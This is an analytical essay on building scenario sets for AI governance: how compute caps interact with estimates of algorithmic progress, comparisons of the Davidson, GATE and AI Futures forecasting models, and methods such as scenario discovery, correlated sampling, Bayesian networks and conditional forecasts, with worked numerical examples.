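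The calculation represents policy as a limit on compute. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year until it reaches a cap at 100 times today's largest training run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute ends at 8,100 instead of 50,625, and capability ends one level lower. If they improve sixfold, effective compute ends at 129,600 and capability stays above the experts. Whether a cap is compatible with that capability therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, but someone judging pairs would have to give a single answer for all rates.

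The Centre for Future Generations multiplies compute growth of four to five times a year by a threefold gain from algorithms, so effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. Four years at that pace would raise it about 21,000- to 51,000-fold, well past the example's top threshold.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because developers usually increase compute at the same time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

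*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. It compares models that a developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, to isolate the effect of compute, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. It estimates algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year when following the most capable models, and 9 times when following those with the most efficient algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5 times a year from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

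The last column applies each central estimate to the example's slowest compute growth, 1.5 times a year.

| Estimate | Gain a year | Range | Effective compute after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 324: modest |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 | 760: modest |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 6,561: most people |
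| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best algorithms | 9 | 3 to 40 | 33,215: above experts |

The same slow growth in compute can therefore lead to any of the three capability levels, even without using the extremes of the ranges. Algorithmic progress of 1 to 50 times a year gives anything from no gain to a gain of 6.25 million times over four years. The fastest and slowest compute growth in the example differ by a factor of only 123. A planner who uses three levels for compute but only one rate for algorithms leaves out the larger uncertainty.

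The range in the 2025 paper is wide because only three families of models had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama. The estimated yearly improvement in algorithms is 5-fold for the first family, 4-fold for the second and 20-fold for the third. Extra compute seemed to help the third family less, so algorithms account for more of its progress in the calculation. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

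On their scale, a 6,561-fold rise in effective compute would add about 1.5 points, or 1.4 times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A planner can't tell from this whether the resulting system would match most people at most cognitive tasks, because no one knows much about where such thresholds lie on the scale.

### When algorithms need compute

Treating compute and algorithms as separate axes can also produce infeasible combinations. Experiments on new algorithms use compute, so slow compute growth may rule out fast algorithmic progress.

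Whitfill and colleagues describe this with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. If E keeps growing steadily, A eventually doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI.

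Rounding the ratio to 1 makes the effect easy to calculate. If experiments keep a constant share of all compute, algorithms then improve each year by the same multiple that compute grows by.

| Compute growth a year | Effective compute if algorithms always gain 3 times a year | Effective compute if algorithms keep pace with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 410 | 26 |
| 3 times | 6,561 | 6,561 |
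| 5 times | 50,625 | 390,625 |

The combination of 1.5-fold compute growth and sixfold algorithmic gains no longer appears. Slow compute growth now results in modest capability, and a compute cap has a much larger effect on capability than it did in the first table. In practice, the same cut in compute would have less effect at first, because algorithmic progress takes time to settle at its new rate.

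Researchers matter as well as experiments. Whitfill and colleagues include them in an alternative version of the equation, using figures for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. With those figures, effective compute still rises only 28-fold when compute grows 1.5-fold a year.

The main equation rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over the research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this. The cell with slow compute and high capability is worth keeping for a forecaster who thinks automated researchers could get far more from each experiment, but not for one who thinks experiments are the bottleneck.

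Compute may also determine how much a known algorithm helps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. The researchers took improvements out of small language models, one at a time and in combination, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Improvements described in other research added less than another factor of ten.

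Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolated such results to 2023 compute levels. Two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, made up 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

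If this is right, multiplying compute by a fixed algorithmic gain overstates what a developer with little compute can do. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, so the size of the effect at the frontier is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2025) assume that the gain is the same at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test this.

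### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues use their equation to forecast the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for 50 per cent reliability on software tasks doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. They estimate that ten times as much training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

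In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at a similar rate until about 2028 and then slows. In that case, AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, the slowdown would delay one-month tasks by seven years. The delays are longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

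The evidence for the link between compute and time horizon comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose fairly regularly with compute in both, with signs of diminishing returns at the highest levels of compute. Allowing for diminishing returns lengthens the delay for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability from two years to seven.

The starting trend matters just as much. Ho et al. (2025) note that the doubling time may have fallen to about four months in 2024. If it stays that short, systems could reach some of these milestones before compute growth slows in 2028, so the slowdown would barely delay those milestones. A scenario set that varies compute growth should therefore also vary when that growth changes.

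### Three models of AI progress

The forecasts above take compute as given. Larger forecasting models also calculate how progress in AI attracts investment and speeds up research, which leads to more progress. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is an early and influential example. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, models the economy more fully. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) succeeds the model behind the *AI 2027* storyline.

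| | Davidson | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main inputs** | compute needed for AGI; returns to research; how fast AI can replace researchers | compute needed to automate all tasks; returns to research; cost of expanding quickly | trend in time horizons; compute; how fast AI improves at choosing experiments |
| **Main results** | time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them | share of tasks automated; investment; size of training runs; world output | dates for full automation of coding and for superintelligence |
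| **Where policy can enter** | a limit on spending | caps on training runs; hardware taxes; research taxes or subsidies | slower growth in compute |
| **A future it excludes** | enough effective compute for AGI, but no AGI | automation that stops permanently before it is complete | fully automated coding that doesn't speed up research |

Davidson's model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run by multiplying the quality of software, the operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. As AGI comes closer in the model, companies spend more and AI systems do more of the research that improves software and hardware. Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as a system that can readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022.

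According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected the world to cross this 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Crossing it in three years requires growth of about 22 times a year. Fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual algorithmic gains give only 15 times a year, so the forecast depends on progress speeding up. Someone who believes AGI needs a paradigm shift could enter a much higher compute requirement, but the model can't represent a world in which no amount of compute is enough.

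GATE is an integrated assessment model like those used in climate research. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips and research, to make people as well off as possible over time. As effective compute grows, it automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. Algorithms in GATE improve with spending on software research, so a cap on training runs has no direct effect on algorithmic progress. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, a limit on experimental compute slows that progress.

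GATE also shows how a developer might get around such a cap. Systems can do harder tasks if they use more compute while they run, for example by trying many solutions and choosing the best. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, using 100 times as much compute at run time has the same effect as using ten times as much in training. If today's systems don't already use this extra compute, the 27-cell example's cap of 100 times today's largest training run would allow the equivalent of 1,000 times. With threefold algorithmic gains, effective compute would reach 81,000, so the cap would no longer keep capability below the experts.

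Automation always reaches 100 per cent in GATE if effective compute rises far enough. Under an optional setting, the planner treats a stall in automation as possible and invests less, but the stall never happens. A user can postpone full automation beyond any date by raising the compute it requires. Because GATE has a single planner, it can't represent companies racing each other or holding back a system for strategic reasons. It also leaves out shortages of training data.

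The AI Futures Model follows AI research more closely. In the model, AI systems first automate coding, then research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. The forecasts are very sensitive to whether the growth of time horizons itself speeds up. Compute for experiments still limits research even after coding has become very fast.

The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model used for *AI 2027*, largely because the AI Futures Project now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. A scenario with a four-year deadline could easily be reachable under the old model but not the new one, even though nothing in the world had changed.

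### Hidden assumptions and missing governments

The strongest reason to distrust a calculated scenario set is that it shows readers only the futures the model's equations allow, whereas a grid with deleted cells at least shows that someone deleted them. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a software-only singularity by assumption. Eli Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, chose inputs for it that give a 38 per cent chance of a similar feedback loop, driven by improvements in research taste alone. Two teams could therefore enter the same compute growth into their models and get very different scenarios.

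Modellers reply that every judgement about a combination rests on some model, and that writing the model down lets others dispute it. Sarma and colleagues count this among the strengths of compute-based models. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors enter their own values in Davidson's model, and GATE and the model by Whitfill and colleagues have similar websites. This works well for someone who disputes a number, but it doesn't help someone who disputes an equation, because a visitor to GATE can change the returns to software research but can't add a shortage of data.

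A simpler model with a different structure is a better check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight. If compute and algorithms continue to improve at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032. This forecast doesn't require full automation of coding or superhuman research taste. Fast progress therefore doesn't depend entirely on those two parts of the larger model, though it does depend on continued compute growth.

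The models also have no governments that react to events. A user of GATE can impose a cap, but no simulated government will impose one after a frightening accident. This matters because OpenAI's pauses in 2026 showed that capability can affect compute. Forecasts can also change what people do. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and may speed up development, while warnings may prompt regulation.

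A team can add reactions to events by stopping a model partway and changing its growth rates. In the 27-cell example, suppose compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year. After two years, effective compute is 225 times its starting level. An accident then leads governments to freeze the size of the largest training run. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate for two more years, effective compute reaches 2,025 times its starting level, enough to match most people. If algorithmic progress also stops, effective compute stays at 225 times its starting level and capability remains modest. Without the freeze, it would have reached 50,625 times. The team still has to decide whether the accident happens and how governments respond, but it makes those choices in order and can publish them as part of the scenario. This would also produce the kind of conditional forecast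 that Sarma and colleagues recommend.

Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model or an influential earlier one by Ajeya Cotra, which compares AI training with the computing capacity of the human brain. The results of Davidson's model depend mostly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which is highly uncertain. Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model before it built GATE, and its estimates of compute and algorithmic progress are used throughout the field, so two models may agree because they share an input.

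Modellers could test their work by using only data from before a certain date and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Ho and colleagues did this with a simple trend line in their 2025 paper, deliberately choosing a difficult cutoff date, September 2024. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year because developers had begun to release models trained to reason. The same test on the larger forecasting models would show how far their forecasts miss when a new method arrives, and whether they would have ruled out what actually happened.

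## Drawing scenarios from many model runs and from probabilities

A model that calculates capability gives one result for each set of inputs, so a team still has to decide which inputs to run. It can postpone that decision by running the model thousands of times over varied inputs and then looking for the conditions under which a plan fails. Researchers at RAND developed this method, called scenario discovery, in the early 2000s as an alternative to written storylines, as ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, explain. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out an influential version in 2010. It works as follows:

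1. Choose a plan to test and a range for every uncertain input.
2. Run the model many times, with different inputs each time.
3. Mark the runs in which the plan fails, for example because it costs too much.
4. Search for the simplest set of input ranges that contains most of the failures and little else.

Analysts call such a set of ranges a box, and each box is a scenario. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives the made-up example "growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4". A box therefore covers many possible futures, whereas a cell in a grid has one level on every axis.

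### Coverage and density

Two measures describe how well a box fits the failures:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box

Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box of 250 runs contains 150 of those failures. Coverage is 75 per cent (150 ÷ 200) and density is 60 per cent (150 ÷ 250). Outside the box, the plan fails in 50 of 750 runs, or about 7 per cent. If conditions start moving into the box, a planner has good reason to reconsider the plan, even though it succeeded in 100 of the runs inside.

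A third measure is how easy the box is to interpret, which usually means how few inputs it restricts. The three measures conflict because a larger box contains more failures but also more successes, and a closer fit usually requires restricting more inputs.

The most common search program, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with a box around all the runs. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice from one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most improves the box. It then checks whether putting any slices back would help. This produces a series of boxes, from which the analyst chooses one.

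### Biomass and 882 runs

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses slightly different software to reanalyse the data from the 2010 article, which Bryant shared. The model has nine uncertain inputs, most of them about biomass energy. The data contain 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest.

| Box | Inputs restricted | Runs in the box | Runs of interest in the box | Coverage | Density |
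|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Chosen | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Simplified | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The tightest box contains no irrelevant runs but leaves out almost half of the interesting ones. In the last row, the analyst drops a statistically insignificant restriction on the cost of cellulosic fuel. The three remaining restrictions are easy to turn into a story in which biomass is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and buyers respond only weakly to price.

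The program could not find a good second box. The other 21 runs of interest were scattered among 787 runs, so no scenario covers almost a quarter of the runs of interest. Readers would not know this if a study published the box without its coverage.

EMA Workbench also applies a decision tree (CART), which splits the runs into eight regions. The best region has 61 per cent coverage and 64 per cent density. Adding the next two raises coverage to 94 per cent but lowers density to 48 per cent. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that CART often does better than PRIM on both measures but can need too many regions to be useful for policy. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) found that users preferred more accurate scenarios, so an analyst should not simplify a box only to make it easier to present.

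### Applying the method to AI

Published applications of these methods cover fields such as climate adaptation, health systems and logistics. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, which proposes a project to apply them to AI governance, reports no existing examples in that field. Some of the necessary models exist. Epoch AI's website for Davidson's model already includes a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model repeatedly on randomly drawn inputs, but an analyst would still have to add a plan and define when it fails. The proposal also warns that if several think tanks adapted the same base model, they would tend to make the same mistakes.

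In the simple model of effective compute, suppose a plan fails if AI surpasses the experts within four years, and that surpassing them takes 10,000 times today's effective compute. Since 10⁴ = 10,000, the plan fails whenever yearly compute growth multiplied by the yearly algorithmic gain is at least 10. Suppose also that compute grows by a factor of 1.5 to 5 a year and algorithmic gains range from a factor of 1 to 6, with every value in each range equally likely and the two drawn independently. The plan then fails in about 52 per cent of runs.

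| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates above 3 | 66% | 99% |
| Both rates above 2 | 98% | 74% |

Neither box fits well, because fast growth in one input can make up for slow growth in the other, so the border between success and failure is a curve that a box's straight sides can't follow. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, notes the underlying assumption of "orthogonal subspaces", meaning that each restriction applies to one input at a time. The analyst can avoid this problem here by using the product of the two rates as a single input. The range "at least 10" then contains every failure and no successes.

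With less familiar models, the analyst may not know which inputs to combine. One version of PRIM first rotates the data so that the box can lie at an angle, but the restrictions then apply to combinations of inputs and are harder to explain. Ter Horst and colleagues tested a decision tree with slanted borders, and it did not outperform PRIM and CART.

### Infeasible runs

Drawing inputs independently can produce infeasible combinations, just as the independent-axis matrix does. In the effective-compute example, about 24 per cent of the failures have compute growth below threefold a year, and all of these need algorithms to improve by more than 3.3 times a year. If algorithms can only keep pace with compute, as in one version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, none of these runs can occur, and the analyst would be warning planners about futures that the model's equations should have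 excluded.

Infeasible runs also distort density and coverage. Suppose that 100 of the 150 failures in the earlier box of 250 runs could never happen. Without them, the box has 50 failures in 150 runs, so density falls from 60 to 33 per cent. Only 100 failures remain in total, so coverage falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* lists factors that could form infeasible combinations. One is whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, and another is whether the island's chip factories are destroyed, defended or seized intact. Drawing these factors independently would produce some runs in which troops seize the factories even though China has only imposed a naval blockade.

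Some inputs can safely be drawn independently. CEVE 421/521's *Lab 8*, a course exercise on flood defences, pairs each of 1,000 random draws of sea level rise and flood risk with a randomly chosen policy for raising a dike. The exercise tests what each policy would do, so the policy should not depend on the sea, even though real authorities would probably build sooner if the sea rose faster. A government can treat its own compute cap the same way, but not another government's cap, which may be a response to AI progress.

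Bryant listed sample design among the questions that still needed theoretical work in 2009. There are at least three ways to include dependence.

The most general method is a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of inputs. In its crudest form, the analyst draws inputs independently and discards any draw that breaks a stated rule. This applies pair deletion to continuous ranges and needs the same justification.

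Correlated sampling needs only one number for each pair of inputs. The analyst draws two independent values, z₁ and e, from a standard bell curve and calculates

z₂ = r z₁ + √(1 − r²) e

where r is the chosen correlation. The analyst then converts z₁ and z₂ into percentiles and reads off the matching values of compute growth and algorithmic gain. With r = 0.8, slow compute (below its median) coincides with fast algorithms (above theirs) in about 10 per cent of draws, compared with 25 per cent if they are independent. (The four-cell matrix gave 5 per cent because r there was the correlation between the high and low levels themselves.) This makes odd combinations rare but does not enforce a firm limit.

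The third option is a network of conditional probabilities, often called a Bayesian network. The analyst draws the causes first, then each effect with a probability that depends on its causes. The invented network below starts with algorithms, which are equally likely to improve fast or slowly. Governments impose a cap in 40 per cent of the fast futures and 10 per cent of the slow ones. The chance that AI surpasses the experts depends on how fast algorithms improve and whether there is a cap.

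| Algorithms | Futures with a cap | AI above experts, with a cap | Futures without a cap | AI above experts, without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 120 (60%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Slow | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| **All 1,000 futures** | **250** | **122 (49%)** | **750** | **285 (38%)** |

A network shows its assumptions about causes, so a critic can reject the 40 per cent without rejecting the rest. But someone has to supply the numbers, and for AI there is little data to base them on.

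### Weighting cells

Probabilities also let an analyst keep unlikely combinations. In the table, slow algorithms, an enforced cap and AI above the experts occur together in only 2 of 1,000 futures. An analyst judging pairs might have ruled out every future with both an enforced cap and AI above the experts. That would delete 122 of the 1,000 futures, most of which have fast algorithms.

A cell with a small probability can rise if the evidence changes. Suppose researchers observe something 20 times as likely in the 0.2 per cent cell as in the other futures. The cell's probability rises to about 4 per cent. If the analyst had deleted the cell, which sets its probability to zero, no evidence could have raised it. A contradictory cell should still get zero, because no observation could support it.

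Assigning probabilities to combinations takes more work than deleting the infeasible ones. A grid with six axes of five levels has 15,625 combinations and needs 15,624 separate probabilities, since the last follows from the requirement that they total 100 per cent. If each axis depends directly on at most two others, a network of these dependencies needs no more than 600. That is still a lot to ask of a panel, and many of the answers would be guesses.

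### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if something else happens, such as AI surpassing the experts if governments impose a cap. Multiplying it by the chance of the condition gives the probability that both happen. In the example, a cap has a 25 per cent chance and AI has a 49 per cent chance of surpassing the experts under one, so the combination has a probability of about 12 per cent. Forecasters can therefore weight a cell without judging it as a whole.

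Sarma and colleagues recommend combining conditional questions with scenario planning. They observe that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts so far, and they expect that combining the two methods will require direction from senior officials.

The model-based forecasts from METR and from Whitfill and colleagues are conditional on compute growth, but not on a policy. To use them to forecast the effects of a cap, a planner would first have to estimate how much the cap would slow compute growth.

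Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. If no government imposes a cap, nobody can check a forecast of what would have happened under one. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, so that forecasters can build a track record. These tournaments could include short-term conditional questions, but only those whose conditions came true could be scored.

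### What a policy reveals and what it does

A forecast given a policy can differ from the effect of that policy. In the invented network, a cap lowers the chance that AI surpasses the experts, from 80 to 60 per cent when algorithmic progress is fast and from 10 to 4 per cent when it is slow. Yet AI surpasses the experts in 49 per cent of futures with a cap and 38 per cent of futures without one, because governments in the example mostly impose caps when progress is fast. Those two forecasts alone could mislead a reader into thinking that caps speed up AI.

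To find the cap's effect, the analyst imagines imposing it in all 1,000 futures, whatever the state of algorithms. AI then surpasses the experts in 32 per cent of them (the average of 60 and 4), compared with 45 per cent if no future has a cap, so the cap lowers the chance by 13 percentage points. Intervening in this way separates cause from correlation, as does drawing policies at random in the flood exercise.

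The conditional questions that Sarma and colleagues recommend seem to be about a policy's effects, but forecasters could read them as being about what the policy's adoption would indicate about the circumstances behind it. It would be better to fix the circumstances first and ask, given fast algorithmic progress by 2028, how likely AI that surpasses the experts would be with a cap and without one. Fixing one circumstance may not be enough, since governments may also respond to accidents or to a rival's progress. The question could instead specify that the cap passes for a reason unrelated to AI, such as a shortage of electricity, although forecasters may find that harder to imagine.

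### The dispute over probabilities

GO-Science does not attach likelihoods to the UK's scenarios, and the OECD's set has none either. The proposal for AI governance similarly favours plans that do well across thousands of futures over preparing for the few that seem most likely.

There is good evidence that probabilities for AI are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal, and report that rewording a survey question can shift the median answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts did no better than non-experts. In a later experiment, experts and skilled forecasters both underestimated progress on AI tests, and the result on one mathematics test fell in the far tail of what they had expected. Sarma and colleagues also warn against planning mainly for futures that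 are comfortable and seem probable.

Forecasters reply that nobody can rank plans without some view of how likely the scenarios are, unless one plan is best in every scenario. Sarma and colleagues also offer an argument for this side, which is that planners who consider only how bad a scenario would be can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

Leaving out probabilities also doesn't stop people from using them. The AI Futures Project describes how someone might defend strict legal liability for AI developers after it fails in a scenario. They might argue that the scenario is implausible because the main danger is deliberate misuse, which is a claim about likelihood. Readers may also treat the share of scenarios in which a plan works as its chance of success. CFG chose its five scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, so working in four of them doesn't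 give a plan an 80 per cent chance of success.

Counting model runs can mislead in the same way. The 52 per cent failure rate in the effective-compute example depends on the ranges the analyst chose. If the analyst had varied compute growth only from 1.5 to 3 times a year, the rate would have been 28 per cent. Density also depends on the chosen ranges, so a density of 60 per cent in a box does not mean a 60 per cent chance of failure.

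A planner often does not need a precise probability. Suppose that preparing now costs 20, while waiting costs 100 if AI surpasses the experts and nothing otherwise. If preparing prevents the whole loss, it is cheaper on average when the chance of AI surpassing the experts is above 20 per cent. Forecasters who put that chance at 30 and 70 per cent would both favour preparing, whereas forecasters at 10 and 30 per cent would favour different plans even though their estimates are closer. A study could publish this threshold beside each scenario so that readers can compare it with their own estimates. A government willing to spend almost anything to avoid the worst outcome might still prepare when the chance was well below 20 per cent.
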